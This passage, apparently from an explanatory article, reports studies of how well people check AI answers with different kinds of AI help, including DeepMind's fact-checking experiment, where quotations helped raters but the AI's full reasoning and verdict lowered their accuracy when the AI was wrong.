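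Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. When the model was wrong, those who had read the arguments were more accurate than the others, though the researchers had not planned to analyse these cases separately. Si and colleagues saw the same pattern in their fact-checking experiment.

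People who have time to research an answer may still not doubt it when it is wrong. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had two groups check long answers from GPT-4 online, one with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them and one without. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

### Helping people who check facts

Google DeepMind researchers tested AI assistance on the kind of work that raters do for AI companies. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters judged 75.1 per cent correctly.

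The researchers accepted the AI's verdict on sentences where its confidence was above 62 per cent and used the majority verdict of several raters for the other 280. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the raters 71.3 per cent. This division raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, higher than the AI or the raters achieved alone, before anyone had seen an explanation.

They then tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences, with about 70 raters in each group. Only one significantly improved accuracy over no help. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent.

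| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Also the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

The first row doesn't quite match the overall baseline of 69.3 per cent, but the pattern is clear. Raters who saw the whole explanation did best when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A version that showed the AI's full case for each side, much like a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

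Dividing the work between the AI and the raters gave 91.3 per cent accuracy overall when the raters had the quotations and 89.3 per cent when they did not. Practice may account for some of this improvement, because the researchers tested the unaided raters earlier and allowed people to take part more than once. In a later round, unaided raters individually scored 82.7 per cent on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1, and dividing the work between them and the AI gave 90.3 per cent.

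Experience had made the raters better at their job by that round, but the full explanation with verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences than no help at all (p = 0.004). The quotations no longer made a significant difference on those sentences (p = 0.65). The raters were practised crowd workers rather than professional fact-checkers, and the AI was least reliable on these cases, but a developer would also be most likely to send such cases to a person.
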